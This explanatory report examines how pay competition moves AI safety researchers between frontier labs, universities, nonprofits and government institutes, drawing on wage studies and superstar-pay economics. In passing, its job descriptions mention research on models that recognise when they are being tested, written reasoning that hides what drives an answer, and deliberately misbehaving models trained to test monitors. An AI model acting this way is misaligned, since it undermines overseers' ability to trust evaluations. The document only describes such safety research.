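# How competition over pay shapes where AI safety researchers work

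## The researchers, their employers and what they are paid with

AI safety research is the study of how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm, through misuse or by acting against the intentions of the people in charge of them, and how to prevent it. Researchers work in universities, nonprofits, government and frontier labs, which are companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that develop the most capable AI models. These employers want many of the same people. The labs can pay far more than the others, and they also build the systems whose risks the researchers study. Competition over pay therefore affects how many people work inside the labs on making those systems safe, and how many remain outside to check the results.

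### Who counts as safety-relevant talent

Safety-relevant talent means people who can find, measure or reduce the risks of advanced AI systems. Job titles are a poor guide to who qualifies, because the work takes many forms. Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* describes a move in late 2025 from a philanthropic funder to a job helping to design the "constitution", a document that sets out how Anthropic's Claude models should behave. Most of the jobs that matter for pay competition are more technical, and three of them give a fair idea of the range.

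An interpretability researcher tries to work out how a trained model arrives at its answers. A large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, consists of billions of numbers that an automatic training process adjusts, so no engineer writes the rules it follows. Anthropic's *Research Scientist, Interpretability* advertisement describes the job as reverse-engineering the algorithms in those numbers. A single unit inside the model usually plays a part in many unrelated ideas, so researchers can't interpret the units one at a time. Anthropic's team instead breaks the model's activity down into "features" that a person can recognise, then traces how features combine into "circuits" that carry out a piece of reasoning. The team found millions of features in one of Anthropic's commercial models, and used circuits to examine whether another model's written reasoning matched its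 actual computation. If such methods become reliable, safety teams will no longer have to judge a model by its behaviour alone.

A model evaluator measures what a model can do, and increasingly what it might do unprompted. According to a job advertisement from METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, the evaluator designs tasks that could reveal a dangerous ability, checks them by studying how well human experts perform on them, and runs them on current models. The evaluator also experiments with "elicitation", meaning ways of drawing out a model's full ability, since a model may fail a test it could pass with a better setup. When METR placed the advertisement, its priority was to find out whether AI agents could do AI research themselves, which would be an early warning that they might soon speed up their own improvement.

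Technical officials do this kind of research inside government. In 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) advertised a *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* role on a team that studies whether tests of AI stay trustworthy when a model can recognise a test, or when its written reasoning leaves out what drives its answer. AISI staff run experiments on models that anyone can download, and may also review labs' safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. They must then explain the results to officials who may never have trained a model.

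These jobs require much the same skills as making models more capable. AISI's list of useful experience includes fine-tuning (further training of an existing model for a purpose) and work on models with more than 100 billion parameters, and the institute will consider people who have worked on language models generally but not on safety. At Anthropic, the interpretability team shares a project with the team responsible for pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. The skills overlap because a researcher who deliberately trains a model to misbehave, to test whether a monitor catches it, needs the same code, chips and judgement as a colleague who trains a model to write better software. A lab hiring for its products can therefore usually find a use for a safety researcher, and the salary it offers reflects the commercial value of those skills.

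The overlap also makes it harder to tell how a given piece of work affects safety. Geoffrey Irving led research teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before joining AISI in April 2024. In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving wrote that the technical work of labs' safety teams makes AI safer but also speeds up AI development as a whole. Irving thought the benefits outweighed this drawback in many cases, but found the tradeoff uncomfortable to live with day to day.

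Nobody has a good count of AI safety researchers. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that the field had about 600 full-time equivalents in technical safety research and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work, up from 300 and 100 in its author's 2022 estimate. The author looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, then made what the post calls an intuitive guess for each organisation. The guesses for large employers look low. The analysis put Google DeepMind's technical safety staff at 30, but a commenter put its safety team at more than 40. The figure for the AI Security Institute was 50, but the institute reports more than 100 technical staff. The author also conceded that labs may employ many people who work on safety only some of the time, and these people would count as safety-relevant talent under any definition based on ability. Even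 at double the estimate, the profession would be small. METR, one of the best-known evaluators, had 31 technical staff by the same analysis, so a lab that hired ten of them would take about a third.

### Four kinds of employer

Universities train the next generation of researchers and give professors room to follow ideas that no company yet has a reason to pay for. Universities usually pay professors' salaries, while outside grants fund much of the research. The University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025) reports a typical grant of $412,500 over two years for work on making AI agents safer, from a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. But universities have far less computing power than companies. At the end of 2024, Stanford HAI's *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* estimated that companies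 had over 1,000 times more, and concluded that no university in the world could build a system to match the companies' best. Chesterman and Loy (2026) write that the centre of gravity in AI research has moved "decisively" to private laboratories. Researchers have moved there too, some completely and some part-time, in what is called the AI brain drain.

Frontier labs run safety teams alongside the teams that build their models, and pay for both with money from investors and customers. Safety staff can study a new model before anyone outside the company has seen it, and can sometimes change how the company trains it. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI claims that labs are especially well placed to do research that depends on frontier models and large amounts of computing power. ("Alignment" is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users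 intend.) OpenAI also says that labs have no comparative advantage in many other kinds of useful research, such as conceptual and theoretical work that may not fit any one company's plans. This concession is more credible than the claim, because a company has an interest in presenting itself as indispensable.

An independent evaluator is an organisation outside both the labs and government that tests AI models or examines developers' safety claims. METR, the most frequently mentioned example, has carried out pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and it publishes research on how to measure what AI agents can do. It is funded by donations, with a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies but accepts free use of their models. Other nonprofits have different policies on company funding.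 Epoch AI's *Support us* page lists engagements for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including the development of a mathematics benchmark for OpenAI. Nonprofits also do their own safety research. One of them, FAR.AI, secured over $30 million in funding commitments in 2025, and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names mostly philanthropic funders as the main sources.

A government AI institute is a taxpayer-funded public body that employs technical staff to test advanced AI, partly so that ministers and officials do not have to rely on companies' claims about what their models can do. The UK's AISI tests leading models before release, advises its own and allied governments, and pays for outside research. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is a unit of the Commerce Department. It evaluates models for national-security risks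 under voluntary agreements with developers, according to NIST, the standards agency that houses it. Its official name is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The change follows an executive order of September 2026 that made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*.

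Some of these groups fund others. AISI is one of METR's funders. OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund that AISI created to support outside researchers, many of them in universities. The fund totals more than £27 million and typically pays between £50,000 and £1 million per project, including projects on subjects far from product development, such as computational complexity and game theory. OpenAI says its gift gives it no influence over the choice of projects. Such grants keep people working outside the labs, but they do not offer the security of a permanent job. Applications are closed and a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* page.

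### What employers can offer

Employers compete most obviously on salary, but the gap in salaries is narrower in some places than a newcomer might expect. METR's *Careers* page advertises base salaries competitive with those of the top AI labs. Base salary excludes shares, which Anthropic tells applicants are part of its full package and which nonprofits and government departments can't offer. If the share price rises, two people on similar salaries can have very different earnings.

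Shares also affect when people leave. Companies that promise shares as pay normally hand them over gradually, on a schedule called vesting. An engineer whose shares vest evenly over four years and who resigns after one keeps a quarter of them and loses the rest. Salary comparisons leave out this loss, which grows if the company does well.

A rival's pay matters even to an employer that cannot match it. A person's outside option, the best job they could take instead of their present one, sets the least their employer must offer. If a lab offers a job to a researcher at a nonprofit, that offer becomes the researcher's outside option, and the nonprofit has to come near it or give the researcher another reason to stay. *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, a fundraising appeal for METR, gives the view of an employer facing this pressure. Labs' arguments that their models are safe increasingly depend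 on fine details of training, so METR needs people who know current lab practice. Labs want those people too, and Barnes wrote that "skyrocketing" pay at AI companies made recruitment depend partly on fundraising. Barnes had every reason to stress this when asking for donations, but the mechanism is plausible.

Researchers also stay or leave because of the work itself. The experiments they can run depend on how much computing power they have, and without access to unreleased models they are left studying last year's systems instead of those about to reach the public. Labs have most of the computing power and model access, but not all of it. AISI gives its staff pre-release access to models from several companies, along with some records of how those models reason, whereas a lab employee would ordinarily see the inside of only one company's models. However, outsiders' access often depends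 on the developer's goodwill, as it does under CAISI's voluntary agreements.

Freedom to publish matters to people whose reputations rest on their papers, and to everyone who might use the findings. Universities have traditionally offered the most of it. AISI promises chances to publish and freedom "to pursue research bets without product pressure", and Anthropic also expects its interpretability researchers to communicate results publicly. Researchers may also be drawn by the sense that their work does some good, and better-funded employers can offer it too. Anthropic recruits interpretability researchers by appealing to the goal of making advanced systems safe, in language a nonprofit might use.

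Economists use the term "compensating differential" for the pay a person gives up, or demands, because of other features of a job. For example, a researcher might accept a lower salary at a public institute in order to publish freely, or demand a large premium to join a lab whose conduct makes them uneasy.

### When the highest bidder is the right employer

In safety research, a high offer is weaker evidence than in many other labour markets that a person's work is worth more in the new job than in the old one. This is because much of the work's value never reaches the employer who pays for it. Some of that value is a knowledge spillover, a benefit of someone's knowledge that reaches others who do not pay for it. For example, AISI gives away its evaluation software, Inspect, and any student can build on it. A lower chance of catastrophe also benefits people who do not pay for it, on a much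 larger scale. A lab does gain from safety work, since customers want well-behaved models, but it has no commercial reason to pay for the benefit to everyone else. Nonprofits and governments exist partly to pay for that benefit, but they have far less money.

The central question is when the employer that offers a researcher the most is also the one where they would reduce risk most.

Researchers seeking the most impact have reached opposite conclusions about where to work. Nicholas Carlini, who studies the security of AI models, spent several months choosing between Anthropic, a new security nonprofit that already had interested funders, and, briefly, a university post. In *Career update*, Carlini wrote that the most important reason for choosing Anthropic was that a company "actually training large models" offered the greatest impact in the near term. Irving moved from labs to government,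 also for the sake of impact. Irving argued that safety methods were advancing too slowly relative to AI itself, that market forces kept pushing companies towards speed, and that governments needed people who could bring the unsolved problems into the open. Irving also argued that very few senior researchers were doing technical work close to policy, so one more would make a large difference. All but one of the people Irving consulted agreed. AISI published the essay to attract recruits, which is a reason for some caution, though the reasoning does not depend on who published it.

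The two positions are compatible. Irving's claim was about the next person to move, given where everyone else already worked, and the essay says it would be bad if all technical safety researchers took jobs close to policy. On this view, the value of a move depends on how many capable people each employer already has and on whether the work needs to happen inside a lab. A researcher who wants to change how a company trains its next model has to work there, but one whose job is to tell the public whether that company's safety claims are justified would lose the necessary independence by taking a lab salary. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (80,000 Hours and Koehler, 2024) gave similar advice to people choosing careers, saying that such a job can be a good or bad idea, depending on the role and the company.

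Much of the direct evidence about safety researchers comes from personal accounts like these, from people senior enough to have had a choice. The firmer measurements, including a study that uses US Census data, cover AI researchers in general, mainly those who left universities for industry.

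## The pay gap and the move from universities to industry

The Census study, *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026), tracked 42,000 AI researchers in the United States from 2001 to 2021 using the wage records that employers file for unemployment insurance. Most earlier work relied on surveys or on the affiliations listed on papers. Researchers who leave universities publish less, so affiliations are a poor way to track them after they move. Wage records still cover them and also show what they earn in the new job.

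### Linking papers to wages

Akcigit and colleagues started from Microsoft Academic Graph, a database of publications that lists authors' names and institutions but not their home addresses. For each author, they searched Census files for people of that name living within 50 miles of the institution, and often found several. They then matched each institution to the Census Bureau's register of businesses and checked which candidates had held a job there within two years of the paper's publication. The method identified 63% of author-paper pairs, and at least one author for 81% of papers. It tends to miss people who live far from the institution they list and people whose names the database gives only as initials.

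A person counts as an AI researcher if they have published most often in one of seven fields: artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, pattern recognition, natural language processing, mathematical optimisation or data science. They enter the data with their first paper. The definition includes a student who wrote one machine-learning paper and then joined a bank, but it excludes engineers who build large models without publishing, and probably some safety researchers whose work appears as reports or blog posts.

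"Industry" is an equally wide category. The study counts people as academics if their highest-paying job is at a college, a university, or a business or computer-training school. Everyone else is in industry, including the staff of nonprofits and hospitals. Academics over 45 who left often went into health care and social assistance, and were much less likely than younger leavers to join the information sector. A professor who left for METR and one who left for OpenAI would both count as having moved to industry, so the study can't show how researchers divide between frontier labs and the organisations that check them.

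### How large the gap is

The top 1% of AI researchers in industry earned at least $595,000 or so a year in 2001 and $1.94 million in 2021. In academia, the threshold for the top 1% rose only from $301,000 to $392,000. (These figures are in 2015 dollars.) The gap between the two thresholds grew fivefold, from $294,000 to about $1.5 million, while the same gap for scientists in all fields grew by 75%. Akcigit and colleagues counted about 22,500 AI researchers in industry around 2020, so the top 1% would be a little over 200 people.

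The pay threshold for the top 10% gives a better idea of the choice facing a strong researcher who isn't famous. Between 2001 and 2021, it rose from $236,300 to $517,300 in industry, again in 2015 dollars, but only from $183,500 to $185,700 in academia. A researcher at this level could have earned about 30% more in industry than in a university in 2001, and nearly three times as much in 2021.

The fall in average academic pay is misleading. The average rose from $73,000 to $87,000 before inflation, a fall of 22% in real terms, while the average salary of American faculty in all subjects hardly changed. Akcigit and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to who was in the sample. As AI grew, universities took on more PhD students and adjuncts (teachers on short contracts), who earn much less than professors. Harvard, for example, pays its computer science PhD students $4,205 a month, according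 to a press report that Parekh quotes in *AI: The Commercial vs Academia war for AI Researchers*. Suppose a department has ten professors on $150,000 and ten students on $40,000, for an average of $95,000. If it takes on ten more students, the average falls to about $77,000, although nobody has had a pay cut. Wage records also leave out some student stipends, which lowers the reported average further. The top-10% figures suggest that senior academics' pay did not collapse but stagnated in real terms, which is still a problem for universities trying to keep them.

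For industry, the error is in the opposite direction. The records include shares when they vest and options when employees exercise them, since both count as wages, but leave out unexercised options and any rise in the value of shares after vesting. An early employee of a company whose value later multiplied could have made most of their money from gains the study does not count.

The bigger limitation is that the data end in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. Pay at the very top has since risen a great deal, if press reports are right. Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years (Schneier, 2026, *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future of Science*). The annual amount is more than twenty times the 2021 threshold for the top 1%, even after adjusting for inflation. But one reported offer doesn't show what most researchers earn, and nobody has yet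 published wage records for these years to compare with the Census figures.

### Who leaves, and where they go

Industry employed 48% of AI researchers in 2001 and 68% in 2019. The number at universities also grew, from about 3,800 around 2000 to 12,000 around 2020, while the number in industry went from 3,500 to 22,500. University researchers continued to write most of the papers. Industry's share of AI papers rose only from 27% to 32%, although its share of patents reached 95%. The field grew quickly and most of the growth was in industry, which describes the change better than "brain drain", a term that suggests a fixed number of people leaving the universities.

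The share of academics moving to industry each year rose from 2.2% around 2010 to 3.4% in 2021. If none came back, about a fifth of academics would leave over ten years at the earlier rate, and nearly three in ten at the later rate. Some do come back, but Akcigit and colleagues found that about 70% of those who left were still in industry five years later.

Most of these leavers were young. In 2021, 6.6% of academics under 40 left for industry, compared with 1.1% of those aged 40 and over. But the younger group includes PhD students, who count as academics if they have published a paper and draw a university wage. Their first company job after graduation counts as an exit, so the exit rate mixes professors who gave up permanent posts with students who may never have intended to stay.

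The share of new AI PhDs going to companies rose from 40.9% in 2011 to 70.7% in 2022, while the share going to academia fell from 41.6% to 20%. These figures are from Stanford's AI Index, as quoted in 爱范儿's *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), a Chinese article on how AI companies are hollowing out universities. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson drew attention to the shift in a 2023 *Science* article on industry's growing dominance of AI research. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites their work for the finding that 70% of new PhDs go straight into industry.

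The change has been slower in computer science as a whole. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) matched conference papers to online career profiles for about 150,000 computer scientists worldwide. Three years after finishing a PhD, 61% of the class of 2005 were in academia, compared with 47% of the class of 2020. The share on the tenure track, the route to a permanent professorship, fell from 26% to 15%, while the share at six large technology firms (Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and IBM) rose from 5% to 11%. The shift away from academia was at least as fast among graduates of leading departments as among others, so the companies were not just hiring people whom universities didn't want.

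Trends like these could arise because companies sought out talented researchers or because people who already wanted company jobs had started to work on AI. Miserocchi and colleagues separated the two explanations using data from ICLR, one of the main AI conferences, which publishes every submission along with the referees' scores and the final decision. For papers with middling scores, acceptance was partly a matter of luck. The study compared first-time authors whose papers ICLR accepted with rejected authors who had similar scores and careers. Acceptance raised an author's chance of moving to one of the six firms by about 3 percentage points after one year, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the two years after that. For students and postdocs the effect reached 9.4 points in the third year, although it lasted only for men. Women at the same stage became more likely to get tenure-track jobs instead.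 These estimates depend on the assumption that scores and career histories capture the relevant differences between the two groups, which is reasonable but impossible to prove. If it holds, companies were choosing people based on public evidence of their ability, often at the very start of their careers.

Large, established firms gained most from the later moves. Akcigit and colleagues defined "incumbents" as employers that were at least 20 years old and had at least 1,000 employees. After 2017, the share of academics under 40 who moved to an incumbent each year rose from 2.6% to 3.8%, while the share moving to other employers stayed flat at 2.6%. The researchers connect the change to the transformer, the model design behind today's chatbots, which Google researchers published that year. Transformers improve with more data and computing power, and large firms had plenty of both. That explanation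 is plausible, but part of the rise may come from reclassification, because Google was founded in 1998 and reached the 20-year threshold in 2018. OpenAI and Anthropic are too young to count as incumbents, so the finding applies better to Google DeepMind than to the other frontier labs.

Some academics earned money from companies without leaving their universities. The share of AI academics with a second job outside academia rose from 9.9% in 2001–2016 to 11.5% in 2017–2021, and the share of their income from such jobs rose from 6.3% to 7.6%. Both figures were flat among scientists generally. The true numbers are probably higher, because these wage records do not include consulting fees. It is unclear whether the trend has continued. Before ChatGPT, many corporate labs let established academics keep a part-time university post. Professors interviewed for Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs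 with huge pay packages* (2025) disagreed about whether such arrangements had become rarer. If they have, universities will lose more of the working time of academics who take company jobs, including their teaching hours.

### What changes after a move

Akcigit and colleagues also studied how a move to industry changes a researcher's work and pay. They used an event study, a method that aligns people's records by the date of some event and compares them before and after it. They compared academics who moved to industry with academics who moved to another university, rather than with everyone who stayed put, because people who change jobs differ from people who don't.

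The study covers moves made between 2004 and 2018. It includes only people who had spent the previous four years in academia and then stayed in their new sector for four years, counting the year of the move. It measures how far the two groups diverged after the move, comparing people of the same age, in the same field and in the same year, and adjusting for each person's usual output. It leaves out the last year before the move, when people looking for a job may already be working differently.

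The regression coefficients are on a logarithmic scale. If *b* is the coefficient for a given year after the move, the expected outcome for people who went to industry is exp(*b*) times what it would have been had they changed in step with the comparison group, so the percentage change is exp(*b*) − 1. The table shows the results three years after the move, with 95% ranges calculated from the published standard errors.

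| Outcome | Coefficient | exp(*b*) | Change | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers per year | −1.04 | 0.35 | 65% fewer | 57% to 71% fewer |
| Patents per year | 1.84 | 6.30 | 530% more | 120% to 1,700% more |
| Earnings | 0.49 | 1.63 | 63% higher | 54% to 73% higher |

The 6.3-fold increase in patents looks large because patents were so rare to begin with. Before moving, the average leaver produced 0.06 patents a year, or one every 17 years. The increase brings that to about 0.38, roughly a third of a patent more each year, and the range around the estimate is very wide. Papers fell by much more in absolute terms, from about 2.1 a year to 0.7, and the chance that a leaver published anything in a given year fell by 30 percentage points, from 65%. The paper describes the pattern as a shift from open science towards proprietary innovation. The evidence for the move away from open science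 is strong, but the evidence for a move towards proprietary innovation is weaker, since most leavers still patented nothing and patents don't cover what companies keep secret.

The 63% rise in earnings is a better guide to what a typical academic gained by leaving than the $1.5 million gap is. The 63% comes from the event study, which follows the same people from one job to the next, while the $1.5 million gap compares different people, the best-paid in each sector. Across all scientists, the equivalent gain was 23%.

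Salaries before the move suggest that most of the researchers who left for industry were junior. On average, they earned over a third less than the academics in the comparison group and had written fewer papers. A 63% raise would have brought their pay roughly level with that of people who moved between universities. These raw averages ignore differences in age, so they are limited evidence, but they are more consistent with postdocs and young lecturers catching up than with star professors getting rich.

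The researchers chose where to go, and more data would not fix this weakness in the method. A researcher who has lost interest in writing papers may move to a company for that reason, and would have published less anywhere. Akcigit and colleagues found no sign that the two groups' publication rates were diverging before they moved, which is evidence against a gradual loss of interest. But a sudden loss of interest could still have caused both the move and the drop in papers.

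Miserocchi and colleagues reached a similar result with different data. They compared people who joined the six large firms with people who entered tenure-track jobs. Five years later, those who joined the firms published about 57% fewer papers than they otherwise would have, with AI papers down 46% and other computer science papers down 65%. This amounts to roughly 1,050 fewer AI papers a year, though Miserocchi and colleagues treat that number with caution because researchers may publish more than usual just before a move to get hired. The two studies agree, so the drop is unlikely to be an accident of how either one measured it. But both compare people who chose their destinations, so neither can show exactly how much of the drop the companies caused.

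### Fewer papers, but are they better?

Publishing fewer papers would matter less if the papers were better, but the evidence on whether they are conflicts. Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues measured how researchers moved between universities and industry, and studied the possible consequences, in *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021). According to a summary by Miserocchi and colleagues, researchers who moved to industry were cited more often, but only for a time. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025), a later paper by Jurowetzki and colleagues, used OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, and found that researchers' work tended to be less novel and less influential after the move.

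The people most likely to go were young, highly cited scholars from leading institutions. Schneier quotes a figure from a 2025 paper, apparently the same study: researchers about five years into their careers with some of the most-cited work were 100 times more likely to move to industry in the following year than ten-year veterans with average citations. This suggests that companies draw on a small part of the academic workforce that universities would find hard to replace. It does not mean that most young stars leave, because the ratio compares two extremes and the veterans hardly ever moved.

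Miserocchi and colleagues found a more mixed effect on quality. People who moved to the six firms became less likely to produce any paper that others cited. They also became more likely to produce papers among the most-cited tenth in AI, but less likely to do so in other parts of computer science. These findings would be consistent with the falling average in Jurowetzki's later study if a few papers from large firms attract enormous attention while most movers publish little. Citations may reflect a company's fame and computing power as well as the quality of an idea.

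Liang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) compared research teams in *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research*. They found that academic teams tended to produce more novel work and industry teams more cited work, and that no type of team led on both novelty and impact. If this pattern holds, a field that loses its academics would lose some of its more unusual ideas, and citation counts would be slow to show the loss. This could matter a good deal in safety research, where the methods needed for more capable systems may not exist yet.

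### Departures in 2025 and 2026

No one seems to have systematically counted recent departures, as the economists Gofman and Jin did for AI professors who left in earlier years. The closest available figure is a rough tally by The Atlantic, which found at least 80 current or former professors at four leading AI companies, according to 爱范儿. The tally covers people from many disciplines who arrived over several years, so it can't be turned into a yearly rate. It is also small compared with the 12,000 academic AI researchers in the Census study, though many of those were students.

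Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, reported a sharp rise in faculty departures in 2026, in an interview with The Information that 张 summarised in *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*. The people named there include Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of the University of Illinois, who both joined Meta in July. Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California went to Google DeepMind in March, officially on leave. Gonzalez expects most colleagues on leave to stay in industry, because it is hard to give up a company's resources and return to graduate students who have very little equipment. This is one person's forecast, but it fits the Census finding that about 70% of earlier leavers were still in industry after five years.

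The labs are also hiring beyond computer science. Google and Anthropic hired three prominent economics professors between May and July 2026 to study AI's effect on jobs, according to Tiku's *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (2026). In September, the dean of Stanford's business school said she worried about losing faculty to AI labs. Two of the school's professors, Andrew Hall and Chad Jones, are away this year, according to The News International's *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (2026).

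A few of the moves were into safety work. Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, won a Fields Medal in July 2026 and announced minutes later that he was joining OpenAI's safety division. Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor who went to Google DeepMind, said she needed the data, computing power and budget that safety research on frontier models requires. Both count as losses to their universities, but whether they are losses to safety research depends on what each could have done by staying and on how much of their work the companies let them publish.

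## Why a few researchers earn so much more than the rest

Superstar researchers at frontier labs earn over $30 million a year, more than ten times as much as most of their colleagues, according to rough estimates in Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026). Under some conditions, a small difference in ability produces a very large difference in pay, so this gap doesn't necessarily mean that they are ten times better at research. If those conditions hold in AI, universities, nonprofits and governments that can't afford the most expensive researchers may still be able to hire people who are nearly as good.

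### The superstar effect

In *The Economics of Superstars* (1981), the economist Sherwin Rosen asked why first-rank performers earn so much more than second-rank ones when most of the audience can hardly tell them apart. Rosen's explanation, which economists call the superstar effect, requires that one person's work reach a large market and that several lesser workers be unable to replace one better worker. Rosen's example, quoted in the Minneapolis Fed's *Perfectly competitive superstars*, is that hearing several mediocre singers in a row is no substitute for hearing one great one.

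Suppose each listener would pay $1 more for the better of two singers. In a hall with 1,000 seats, that preference is worth $1,000 a night. If the singers make recordings and ten million people buy one, the same preference is worth $10 million, although neither singer has improved. Plumbers don't get this advantage because they can only fix one sink at a time. Pay in ordinary occupations fits this pattern. Using US labour statistics, Epoch AI calculated that an actor at the 90th percentile earns 4.2 times as much as the median actor, while the ratio for truck drivers is 1.4.

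Economists disagree about whether the second condition is necessary. In *Substitution and superstars*, Perri (2014) argued that Rosen's model works without it, because better performers earn more by selling more. But a researcher normally has one employer and can't sell the same year's work to several labs, so better researchers have to earn more through a higher rate of pay. In Perri's model, high rates depend on lesser workers being poor substitutes.

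### How much a slightly better person is worth

Suppose a lab has a project worth $10 billion, and a researcher who is 1% better than the next candidate would raise its value by 1%. The lab can pay that researcher up to $100 million more than the other candidate without losing money. On a $10 million project, the same researcher would be worth only $100,000 more.

The premium also shrinks if the lab can hire two people instead of one. Suppose ordinary researchers cost $1 million each. If two of them together can match the better researcher, the lab will pay the better one at most $2 million, a premium of $1 million, however large the project. If the second ordinary researcher closes only 90% of a $100 million gap in the value added, the pair still adds $10 million less than the better researcher would, so the premium can reach $11 million.

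These figures are ceilings, and actual pay depends on the next-highest bidder. If the only other lab that wants the researcher has a $6 billion project, it will stop bidding at a premium of $60 million, and the first lab needs to offer only slightly more.

*Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* (Gabaix and Landier, 2008) models many firms bidding at once for chief executives, but the logic applies to anyone whose effect grows with the size of what they work on. Each firm hires one person, choosing whoever adds the most value after subtracting their pay. The largest firm gains most from a given improvement in talent, so it outbids the others for the best person. The second-largest firm hires the second-best person, and so on.

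At each rank, the extra pay for a slightly better person equals the extra value that person brings to the firm at that rank. Adding up all these steps, from the bottom of the ranking to the person ranked *n*, gives that person's pay:

w(n) = D × S(r)^(β/α) × S(n)^(γ − β/α)

| Symbol | Meaning | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| w(n) | Pay of the person ranked n, where 1 is the most talented | |
| S(n) | Value of the firm ranked n, where 1 is the largest | |
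| S(r) | Value of a reference firm, which stands for the size of firms in general | r = 250 |
| α | How steeply firm size falls with rank; at 1, the tenth-largest firm is a tenth of the size of the largest | About 1 |
| β | How the gaps in talent between neighbouring ranks change; at 1 they are equal, and below 1 they widen towards the top | About 2/3 |
| γ | How a person's effect grows with firm size; at 1, the same person adds the same percentage to a firm of any size | About 1 |
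| D | A constant, equal to −C × r × T′(r) / (αγ − β) | |
| C | How strongly talent affects a firm's earnings | |
| T′(r) | The change in talent from one rank to the next at the reference firm; it is negative, because talent falls as the rank number rises | |

The formula assumes that firm sizes and gaps in talent both follow power laws, and that αγ is greater than β. Data on large firms support the assumption about size. The assumption about talent is harder to check, but it is approximately true near the top of almost any standard distribution.

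With these estimates, pay is proportional to S(r)^(2/3) × S(n)^(1/3). If one firm becomes eight times as large and the others stay the same size, the pay of the person running it doubles. If every firm becomes eight times as large, everyone's pay rises eightfold, because every firm bidding for talent now has more to gain from it.

Very small differences in ability can produce large differences in pay. Gabaix and Landier estimated that replacing the 250th-ranked chief executive with the best one would raise the firm's value by only 0.016%, yet the best earns over 500% more. The largest firm is about 250 times the size of the 250th, and in their model pay rises with the cube root of firm size, so its chief executive earns about 6.3 times as much. A gain of 0.016% on a $10 billion project would be worth $1.6 million, so a $100 million premium requires a much bigger difference between candidates,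 or a much bigger project.

The model fits data on executives fairly well. Among the 1,000 largest American firms between 1992 and 2004, pay rose by 0.37% for each 1% increase in the firm's own value and by 0.72% for each 1% increase in the value of the reference firm, close to the predicted one-third and two-thirds of a percent. Gabaix, Landier and Sauvagnat later tested the model in *CEO Pay and Firm Size* on years the first study had not covered. Firm values fell by 17% in 2007–2009 and pay fell by 28%. In the next two years, values rose by 19% and pay by 22%.

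Schneier notes that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent $380 billion on AI in 2025 and expected to spend $650 billion in 2026, an increase of 71%. If the value of every lab's projects grew at that rate, the model would imply a 71% rise in top pay. If only one lab's projects grew that much, top pay there would rise by about 20%. These numbers only illustrate how the formula works, because spending is a poor measure of value and the exponents come from data on chief executives.

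### Do the conditions hold in AI?

Epoch AI argues that AI research meets both conditions. The first clearly holds. ChatGPT has almost a billion users, all served by a handful of models, so one researcher's improvement can reach every user at once.

The second explanation, according to Epoch AI, is that computing power limits progress at a lab. A lab can run only so many experiments, and hiring more researchers doesn't give it more chips, so it needs someone with the judgement to pick the right experiments and learn from them. Epoch AI gives the example of a lab that can run ten large experiments at a time. A superstar gets insights from three of the ten, and a "merely very good" researcher gets insights from two. Hiring more very good researchers hardly helps, because they end up with the same two insights.

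A lot depends on that last assumption. If two very good researchers had only one insight in common, they would have three between them and match the superstar. If their insights were completely unrelated, they would average 3.6 between them and do better. Epoch AI accepts that researchers differ in what they are good at, but it has no data on how much their ideas overlap. The superstar in the example also has 50% more insights than a very good researcher, which is more than a slight advantage. The example explains how a shortage of computing power could make a lab pay for quality over quantity, but it is weaker support for the claim that superstars need to be only slightly better.

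Epoch AI expects the effect to grow, because more people will use AI and because experienced researchers will direct large numbers of AI agents. But Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that some of the researchers worry their bargaining power will shrink as AI takes over more of the work of improving models. Both could be right at different times. Good judgement would become more valuable while agents could run experiments but not choose them. If agents could also choose experiments, they would provide the substitute that Rosen's second condition rules out.

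### The record offers of 2025 and 2026

Labs do not normally publish researchers' contracts, and most of the highest figures come from Meta's recruitment for its superintelligence lab in the summer of 2025. The best-supported figure is $100 million, which two executives with opposing interests have both cited. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered OpenAI staff $100 million signing bonuses. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* reports that Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told employees that some new hires had received offers of that amount, but as total pay rather than a signing bonus, and only for a small number of leadership roles.

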